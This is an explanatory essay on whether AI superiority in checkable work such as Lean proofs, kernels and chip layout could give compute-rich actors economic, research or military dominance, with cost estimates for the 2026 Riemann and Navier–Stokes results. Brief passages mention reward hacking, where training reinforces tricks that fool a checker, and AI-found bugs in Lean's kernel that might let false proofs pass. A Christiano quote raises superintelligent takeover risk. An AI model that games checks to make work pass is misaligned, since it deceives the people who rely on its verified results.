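# What superhuman AI in mathematics, code and chip design is worth to those with the most computing power

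## The question: can an advantage in checkable work become dominance?

A checkable domain, also called a verifiable domain, is a field in which someone can test a proposed answer quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually with a machine. Mathematical proof, most programming and much of computer chip design are checkable. AI systems have advanced fastest in these fields, and in several of them they now outperform the best people. The companies that run the strongest systems are also among the largest users of computing power. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much power over everyone else these companies could gain from superiority in checkable work alone.

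The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Few people expected a proof so soon. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) had given a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year.

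Life outside mathematics changed much less in 2026. Most people used AI every day, but their jobs and commutes stayed the same, and productivity grew at a healthy but unexceptional rate. Either the effects of the new abilities are still to come, or such abilities affect the wider world less than their difficulty suggests.

### What makes work checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei begins by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

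Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
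5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

These conditions matter because of how reinforcement learning works. A model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Fast and accurate scoring allows many informative adjustments. A checker is also useful after training. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, as a clever form of guess-and-check. It generates candidates for one hard problem and keeps improving on the best, so more computing power allows more guesses. For an unsolved problem of great value, the user wants a system tuned to that single problem, even though such tuning counts as a fault in ordinary machine learning.

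The Riemann proof shows how work can be checked without anyone having to understand it first. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can test every step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof.

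Even here, keeping noise low took effort. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a spike that year in bugs that AI models found in Lean's kernel, the small trusted core that accepts or rejects proofs, and in rival checkers. Such a bug might let a false proof through. Breitner had not seen an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools) exploit one without being told to, but he was worried enough to build a checker with its own proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. He had only just finished it when the Riemann proof arrived.

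The table below shows roughly how six tasks measure up to Wei's conditions. A kernel in the second row is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on an AI chip, which is different from Lean's core.

| Task | Agreed standard? | Time to check one answer | Many checks at once? | Noise | Graded score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Seconds; about a day for Riemann | Yes | Very low | No, pass or fail |
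| Kernel | Yes: same output, less time | Seconds | Yes | Low, though tests cover only some inputs | Yes, speed |
| Chip layout | Mostly; speed, power and area trade off | Hours in simulation, months in silicon | In simulation | Moderate | Yes |
| New drug | Largely: patients improve without undue harm | Years | Barely; every trial needs patients | High | Partly |
| Military campaign | Disputed | Months or years, and only once | Only in war games | Very high | No |
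| Alliance | Disputed | Decades | No | Very high | No |

Chip layout is a borderline case. Software can score thousands of arrangements overnight, but those scores are estimates, and the final test is the manufactured chip. A drug has an agreed standard of success but few of the other features that make work easy to check. A campaign or an alliance lacks even an agreed standard. Competent historians can disagree about whether an alliance prevented a war or provoked one, and nobody can rerun the decades without it.

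Wei points out, though, that work done in advance can make a task easier to check: an answer key does this for a mathematics contest, and a good set of tests does it for a program. An industry now does the same for ordinary office work. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) puts its size at $10 billion and describes how it operates. A firm hires, say, a specialist in cross-border company buyouts to build a simulated deal with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy such environments by the thousand to train their models. These criteria meet the conditions of speed and scale, but they are much less certain to meet the condition of low noise, because a buyout that satisfies the specialist's list can still lose money five years later.

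### Who has the computing power

A compute-rich actor is a company or state that can devote far more computing power than its rivals to training and running AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading American developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the top two overlap. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

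None of the top few has far more computing power than the others. The widest gap anyone has measured is between countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Both pieces attribute much of the gap to American export controls, so a state can shape this contest without owning any data centres.

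Owning chips is also different from being able to use them. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, while Google DeepMind cannot use much of what its parent company owns because Google rents it out or needs it for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. Developers that rent depend on other companies for their computing power, and some of those companies are competitors.

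Owning the chips also brings a stock of models that nobody outside can use. Outsiders learn what these models can do when the owner chooses to tell them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a long-standing result on a related problem. In September an internal OpenAI model settled a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which Scientific American covered the same day in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

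The other asset is money to run many agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI's own figures for its researchers. The heaviest tenth of AI users among them went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day per person at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, a working year's use would come to about $1.75 million per person, more than most university departments could spend on one researcher.

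### What dominance would mean

Dominance can take at least three forms. The strong version of economic dominance is a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's extra output funds still faster growth and so keeps widening its lead over a follower. Research dominance means making discoveries so much faster than everyone else that rivals cannot catch up by reading what the leader publishes or copying what it sells. Military dominance has the most developed theory.

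That theory goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant technological and other advantages great enough to enable their holder to achieve complete world domination, though a holder might decline to use them. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage needed also depends on the state of the world, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a state that can ruin its enemies but would be ruined in return does not dominate them.

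A lead is much weaker than dominance. The leader has better models, or has them sooner, but its rivals still make their own decisions. The early Cold War shows how large the difference can be. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, as Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up. The idea got no further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead, and the opportunity closed as the Soviet Union built its bombers and missiles.

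From this history, Pimpale draws a stricter definition: an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has the ability and a plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. Against a nuclear power, that means removing the other side's ability or readiness to strike back. Including political will blurs Bostrom's distinction, and a critic could object that political will changes faster than arsenals. But the stricter definition is probably more useful for judging what a democratic government or a company could really do with a breakthrough.

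### Two positions

On one view, superhuman ability in checkable work would bring much wider power, because so much else depends on that work. Codes protect military and financial secrets, and breaking them is a mathematical problem. (By early December 2026 the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page was listing reports that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.) Software runs power grids and weapons. Better chip designs mean more computing power. Most importantly, AI research itself may be checkable. Patel argues that AI developers care little about theory and mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which an experiment can settle. If so, the abilities that made AI superhuman at mathematics will also produce better AI, which will acquire whatever abilities present systems lack. Paul Christiano, who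 heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, goes furthest. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. He puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down.

The opposing view is that these levers achieve nothing by themselves, because someone has to decide which messages are worth reading, what to do about their contents, and whether an attack on a power grid would end a war or widen it. No checker scores those decisions in advance. The physical world also imposes delays. Pimpale summarises the case of critics of the decisive-advantage idea, who argue that a wonder weapon needs experiments, energy and a place in an existing army, and that secrets leak in the meantime. In economics,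 Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, fully accept that an explosion in capabilities is under way, but they regard growth above 10% a year as extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that critics such as the writer Ramez Naam doubt the self-improvement argument itself. They hold that each gain in AI research requires more resources than the last, so faster researchers need not produce runaway progress.

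Both camps can cite the Riemann proof as evidence. Williams quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also allows for the opposite reading, that the skill does not extend far past mathematics and code and the same models struggle to plan a wedding.

The second position is easy to overstate, because a compute-rich actor that already employs competent generals, managers and diplomats does not need superhuman judgement from its machines. The objection holds only if ordinary human judgement, combined with superhuman results in checkable work, still falls short of dominance, perhaps because it is too slow to use what the machines produce or because rivals have equally good judgement. The first position also has a weakness, which is the step from better AI research to better everything. An experiment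 can show that a new model scores higher, but only on tasks that somebody already knew how to check.

### From computing power to lasting advantage

Whichever side is right, the route from a data centre to dominance runs through five stages:

1. Computing power: the chips, the electricity and the right to use both.
2. Checked result: an answer that a checker has accepted.
3. Usable capability: a version that works outside the conditions of the test, such as an attack that succeeds on a real network.
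4. Deployment: people with the authority to do so put it to use, on a scale that matters.
5. Lasting advantage: the holder gains from it before rivals can copy it, buy it or defend against it.

The Riemann proof has reached the second stage, and mathematicians are still searching its 17 million lines for ideas that would apply to other problems. A faster kernel can pass through the third and fourth stages within a single company, because the engineers who commission it also run the machines that will use it. Exploiting a broken cipher takes an intelligence service at the fourth stage, and the break loses its value at the fifth once the other side changes its codes.

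## How computing power buys results that can be checked

An actor with a lot of computing power can use it to get checked results in two ways. It can train a better model, using a checker to score the model's attempts. It can also use inference compute, the computing power for running a model, to have an existing model attempt the same problem many times. Outsiders with money can often pay for these repeated attempts, but very few can pay for the training.

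### Two ways to use a checker

In reinforcement learning, the model writes, say, 64 attempts at each problem, and the checker marks each one right or wrong. After enough rounds, the model may solve on the first try a problem it used to solve once in a hundred tries.

In this simple version, a batch teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures. If all 64 attempts fail, the results don't show which reasoning was better. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in a batch of 64 only about 6% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and must keep finding harder ones as it improves.

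Search happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. A controlling program prompts the model for a candidate, runs the checker, keeps anything useful and repeats. If the checker reports only pass or fail, the program can keep only complete successes. Lean makes it possible to keep partial progress, because it can separately test the smaller results, called lemmas, that make up a long proof, and its error messages point to the line that failed. Graded scores, such as those AlphaEvolve uses, help further.

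Training and search can partly replace each other. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, a search needs 1/p attempts on average. Training that raises p from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the average from 1,000 attempts to 10, which is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in the search budget. A developer pays for that training once and gets a higher p on thousands of problems, but has to pay for a new search on each problem.

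### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The buyer needs no insight into the problem because the checker identifies the correct answer.

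In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said he expected the models of the time to solve some hard problems at least once in something like a million attempts. He thought some recent results were arguably examples of this, though he wondered how interesting those problems were. Even at $100 an attempt, a million attempts would cost $100 million, and only a handful of organisations could spend that on one theorem. If much of mathematics needed this kind of search, the richest organisation would have almost no competition there.

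The formula is too optimistic for many real problems. When p is zero, more attempts don't help. It can be zero because the model lacks an idea that the proof requires or because the statement is false.

Attempts also tend to fail in the same ways, because they come from the same model with the same blind spots. If a model has a success rate of 0.001 per attempt on every problem in a set, it will solve about 63% of them after 1,000 attempts at each and 95% after 3,000. If half the problems are beyond it and the other half have a success rate of 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the model will solve about 43% after 1,000 attempts and 50% after 3,000, and further attempts will solve no more. A buyer who knows only the average therefore cannot tell whether another thousand attempts are worth the money.

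Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If it must write the whole proof before anything checks it, its chance of being right is about one in a million. If a checker tests every step and the program keeps the good ones, the model needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 in all. But the twentieth step still has to wait for the nineteenth, so 10,000 machines would finish the chain only a little sooner than a few machines. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) gives a small example of this delay. The blogger had obtained a mathematical result with publicly sold models and expected to need at least a month to formalise it (rewrite it in Lean). Each round of rewriting and compiling took 10 to 30 minutes. Checking a finished proof was quick,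 and most of the time went on failed versions.

### Why a good checker has to be very good

A search produces far more wrong answers than right ones, so even a small fault in the checker can mean that most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it passes all 100 right ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted answers, or about 9%, are right.

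More computing power doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are false, because ten times as many answers bring ten times as many acceptances, both correct and false. A better checker would reduce it. If the checker passed only one wrong answer in a million, about one accepted answer in a thousand would be false. Training against a weak checker is even riskier, because training reinforces whatever passes, including tricks that fool the checker. Researchers call this reward hacking.

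OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that it is hard to establish without expert review whether an ordinary written proof of a research-level problem is correct. A company that generated 100,000 such proofs could not find enough experts to read them. Lean removes most of this difficulty, but people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. An expert can do this quickly for a famous problem with a short statement, but for hundreds of specialised problems at once, it may well become the slowest part of the work.

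### What solving a problem has cost

The broadest measurements come from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Problems in the top 300 had been resolved at about 1% a year. Almost a third of them were resolved in these six months, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old rate.

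The sums were small. Binder estimates that finding a solution took a mean of about $110 worth of computing, based on nine problems with usable data. For 49 problems, he puts the mean cost of formalising the solution, or putting the proof into a form that a machine could check, at $940. Formalising a proof therefore cost about eight times as much as finding it, although the two averages cover different sets of problems. For comparison, he assumes that a human solution takes at least one paper's worth of effort, or roughly four and a half months of full-time research, and he regards even that as optimistic.

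These figures leave out the cost of training the model and cover only problems that the AI solved. Binder calls them highly uncertain, because the companies do not publish how much computing they used and only sometimes publish enough to estimate it well. Nine problems is also a small sample, and companies may be more willing to publish figures for cheap successes than for expensive ones.

Published figures can be imprecise. OpenAI's summer 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, covers ten problems whose main result nobody had improved on for at least a decade. It puts the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for finding "solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, based on the public price of an earlier OpenAI model. The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten, or $200 each, which would be close to Binder's mean. The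 software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as nearly $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes problem is the exception to these low costs. It asks whether speeds in an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. Binder estimates that solving it took $2.7 million of computing, about 24,000 times his mean estimate for other problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company spent the money.

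On September 1, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, because one of these statements might have no proof. They also posed an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question in about 50 hours.

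After this success, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a solution 88 hours after the start, showing that the motion can break down. Formalising the solution took another 17 hours.

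The agents kept partial results and built on them, and people decided where to direct the effort, so the run was very different from 10,000 independent attempts. It also built on years of human work. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The two mathematicians' version needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining task was to make that force smooth.

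With enough computing power to run 10,000 agents at once, about 100 years of work by a single agent took 88 hours. Nobody has reported whether fewer agents with more time would have found the same proof.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion for all the problems in the effort. The cost depends on the price per token, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the internal model costs to run. Willison (2026) priced all 300 billion at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time, and got $15 million, or $50 per million tokens. Binder's $2.7 million, spread over 130 billion tokens, is about $21 per million. The $10 row in the table illustrates a low running cost.

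| Price per million output tokens | Navier–Stokes alone (130 billion tokens) | All problems attempted (300 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| $21, implied by Binder | $2.7 million | $6.2 million |
| $50, public price used by Willison | $6.5 million | $15 million |

OpenAI's own statements are consistent with any figure in the middle of this range. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes executives who said "millions of dollars". Estimates based on public prices may overstate what the run cost OpenAI, because those prices include a profit margin. They could also be too low, because the internal model may be more expensive to run than Astra and the table leaves out the text that the agents read.

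Formalising the proof was probably expensive too. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to do it by hand. In a comment on the blog post, a reader said that OpenAI had used $1 million or $2 million of computing, about a tenth of what the human work would cost. The comment is weak evidence, but the amount is plausible given Binder's estimate for the solution.

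Even $15 million is less than three hours' worth of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion computing budget for 2026.

### Hundreds of results at once

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by a new unreleased model. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average about three hours of the computing behind ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium subscription. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results needed only a single prompt to a single agent.

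*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts those three hours into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 per result. That covers only the successful run, and a buyer who cannot tell in advance which problems will be solved also has to pay for the failures. The success rate was 372 in 4,000, or 9.3%, so there were almost ten failures for each success. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each result costs about 10.75 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000.

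Failures may cost more than successes, since an agent that finds a proof can stop early while one that finds nothing runs to its limit. The price also depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The table gives the price under different assumptions.

| What the price covers | Low | High |
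|---|---|---|
| A successful run only | $100 | $1,000 |
| Any result, if failures cost the same | $1,100 | $11,000 |
| A full solution, if failures cost the same | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| Any result, if failures cost three times as much | $3,000 | $30,000 |

None of this includes the experts' time. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

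### Was the model scarce, or the money to run it?

Many university departments could afford $11,000 for a major theorem. The blogger at Grey Enlightenment spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a single result. But nobody outside OpenAI could have bought the October results, because the model was not on sale. For most of the problems solved so far, the search was cheap, but few people had access to the strongest model.

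The pattern in Binder's ranking fits this explanation. AI resolved five of the ten most-discussed problems, four of the next 20, 23 of the next 70 and 63 of the next 200. Apart from the top ten, it resolved famous problems at about the same rate as more obscure ones. A better model that raises p on almost every problem would produce this fairly even pattern. If the size of the search budget had determined which problems were resolved, the companies would probably have resolved the obscure ones first and left more of the famous ones open. The evidence is suggestive at best, because fame is a poor measure of difficulty, and Binder acknowledges that the companies may have put extra effort into the most famous problems.

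The October failures are harder to interpret. At one extreme, the model had the same 9.3% chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems. Ten independent attempts at each would then have solved about 62% of them, or nearly 2,500, for between $4 million and $40 million. At the other extreme, 372 problems were easy for the model and the rest were beyond it, so ten attempts would have solved the same 372 as one. The truth must lie somewhere between. If it is near the first extreme, a company with a big budget could solve thousands of problems that poorer rivals would miss even with the same model. OpenAI has not published how the success rate rises with repeated attempts, which would settle the question.

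Public tests do not fill the gap. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs for each problem in its collection of open problems, with a budget of one million output tokens per run. A program checks the answers, and a mathematician confirms any success before it counts on the main chart. Four runs will nearly always reveal a problem that a model solves half the time. But if the model's chance of success is 0.001 per run, four runs will miss the problem in 996 cases out of 1,000, although a few thousand runs would probably solve it.

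A few problems needed both the model and a large budget, and Navier–Stokes is the best documented of them. In the October release, OpenAI made exceptions to its standard procedure for a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and for a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Leech and colleagues infer from the exception that the zeta result used far more than three hours of computing. Solving such problems may cost millions of dollars, but governments and large foundations could pay that if the companies would rent them the model.

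Skilled people could partly make up for a weaker model. Before OpenAI's run, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem using Claude and Codex extensively, but according to Willison they had worked on it for almost a year. OpenAI's agents solved a different version in about 50 hours.

Computing power matters even when the search needs little of it, because training the model takes a lot. Binder notes that the leading companies spend billions of dollars on a single training run, mainly to improve coding and other work that customers pay for, and that skill at mathematics is largely a side effect. Someone who could afford to run searches but not to train a leading model would gain little by spending more on searches with a weaker one. If the weaker model's chance of success per attempt (p) is one in a million and the leader's is one in ten, matching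 the leader would take 100,000 times as many attempts.

### The computing that nobody has disclosed

Anthropic and Alpöge have not disclosed how much computing power it took to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result of all. Grey Enlightenment lists what is public: 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, an unpublished AI-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and about six weeks from the draft to the complete formalisation. The draft was far too long for a model to read at once, so Alpöge must have had some system for dividing the work and tracking what depended on what. The blogger guesses that the project used at least 1,000 times as much computing power as the blogger's own result, which would cost at least $1.3 million at consumer prices.

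The length of the Riemann proof gives a very low minimum for its cost. If a line of Lean takes about 15 tokens, writing out the finished code once would take some 260 million tokens and cost $13,000 at $50 per million. The true cost must be many times higher, since it includes the reasoning, the draft and every version that Lean rejected. The Navier–Stokes run used 500 times as many tokens as this minimum, but no public information shows whether the Riemann proof needed more or fewer.

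The missing figure would also help to show which of the two methods produced the proof. An unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026. If the formalisation took six weeks, a draft of the proof existed by about early October. A better model, a much larger search and Alpöge's own guidance could each explain the later success.

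## What solved mathematics has been worth outside mathematics

Nobody has announced a product that depends on the Riemann proof. A theorem usually has to go through three more steps before it is useful to anyone except mathematicians. First, people have to understand the method behind the proof well enough to apply it elsewhere. Next, someone has to turn the method into an algorithm that beats existing ones on inputs of a realistic size. Then engineers have to build the algorithm into something people use. AI made many theorems cheap to prove in 2026, but it is much less clear how much it has sped up these later steps.

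### Number theory before encryption

RSA, an encryption method that has protected internet traffic for decades, is the standard example of pure mathematics that became useful. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented it in 1977. Decryption works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. Engineers can estimate how long generating a key will take from the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. It states that about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. A computer that needs a 1,024-bit prime picks random numbers of that length and tests each one. About 1 in 710 is prime, so a computer that skips even numbers needs about 355 tries on average. *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026) explains that this estimate is the theorem's only contribution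 to cryptography.

The gap between proof and use was therefore 81 years for the prime number theorem and 214 years for Euler's theorem. As late as 1940, the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory. Mathematicians knew these theorems well, so slow understanding explains little of the delay. The need for them arose only when strangers began to exchange secrets over computer networks. A machine that could explain Euler's theorem perfectly in 1800 would not have made it useful. But once a need appears, AI could shorten the delay by searching centuries of published theorems for one that meets it.

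### A proof of what everyone assumed

Key Material's short answer to what the Riemann proof means for cryptography is "nothing at all". The main reason is that people who needed the hypothesis had long assumed it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which are now certain. But engineers could use such results before the proof and see whether the software worked.

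One example is testing whether a number is prime. The usual method, the Miller–Rabin test, runs a short calculation with a randomly chosen number called a base. If the number being tested is composite (not prime), a random base will show this at least three times out of four. After 40 bases, the chance of missing a composite number is below one in 10^24. A generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers, removes this risk by guaranteeing that some base below 2(ln n)² will show that a composite number n is not prime. But for a 1,024-bit number, that means trying up to about a million bases instead of 40, which nobody who generates keys would choose to do.

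Leech and colleagues, writing for the research site Paradigm 3, apply the same reasoning to an earlier step towards the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's October proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip. They rate its significance as unprecedented if true and its practicality as "none", because the algorithms it makes deterministic (free of random choices) already have fast random versions. The proof was immediately useful within mathematics, and four other papers in the same release cite it.

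Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof of his hypothesis because it seemed dispensable for his immediate purpose, a remark the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Any practical benefit would probably come from the proof's method, which is hard to learn from 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes a strong intuition that the argument will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Until then, people outside number theory have gained only certainty about a result they already assumed was true.

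### Faster on paper

Results about algorithms sound more practical, and they include several of the most surprising AI results of 2026. Theorists rank algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that takes 10^30 × n steps for n items therefore ranks above one that takes n² steps, although the second is faster on every input of fewer than 10^30 items. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it wins only on inputs too large to occur in practice. vitalik.eth (2026) judges in *What AI math is like* that most, but not all, of the recent AI discoveries appear to be galactic.

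The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a better bound can guarantee little. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying all the combinations takes 2^n steps, and the best methods with proven bounds had reduced this to roughly 2^(0.4n). The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, such as n divided by its logarithm.

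Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps, which satisfies the definition. With 1,000 variables, it needs about 2^1,003 steps, which is worse than trying every combination. It becomes faster than the old 2^(0.4n) method only when log₂ n passes 25, at about 34 million variables. At that size, both methods need around 2^13,000,000 steps, more than any computer could finish.

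The bound also describes the hardest cases, which engineers rarely meet. Existing programs can solve some 3-SAT problems with millions of variables, such as those used to check chip designs, because these problems have a structure that the programs can exploit.

There was hardly anything left to gain from a faster way to find minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length or price, that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*) reports a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song with a deterministic algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of links. AI generated the main ideas. Theorists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, but since 2000 they had known one that comes within a factor of 5 of that running time for any network that could physically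 exist. Since 1995 they had also known one that achieves it on average by using random choices. Most programmers use neither, because simpler methods from the 1950s are fast enough.

The gain in integer multiplication is extremely small. The best earlier algorithm multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, David Harvey (2026) writes that most experts believed this was optimal, and he finds OpenAI's faster bound plausible. According to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, the first improvement lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 by about 1.6 × 10^-55. For numbers a trillion bits long, where log n is about 40, the new algorithm would save about 6 steps in every 10^55, even if both algorithms had the same hidden constants.

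1337isnot1337 reports in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)* that contributors to a public project have since increased the reduction to about 0.003, if OpenAI's underlying framework is correct. That is an enormous relative improvement, but it would save about 1% on trillion-bit numbers, again assuming equal constants. Halving the running time would require numbers with more than 2^(10^100) bits.

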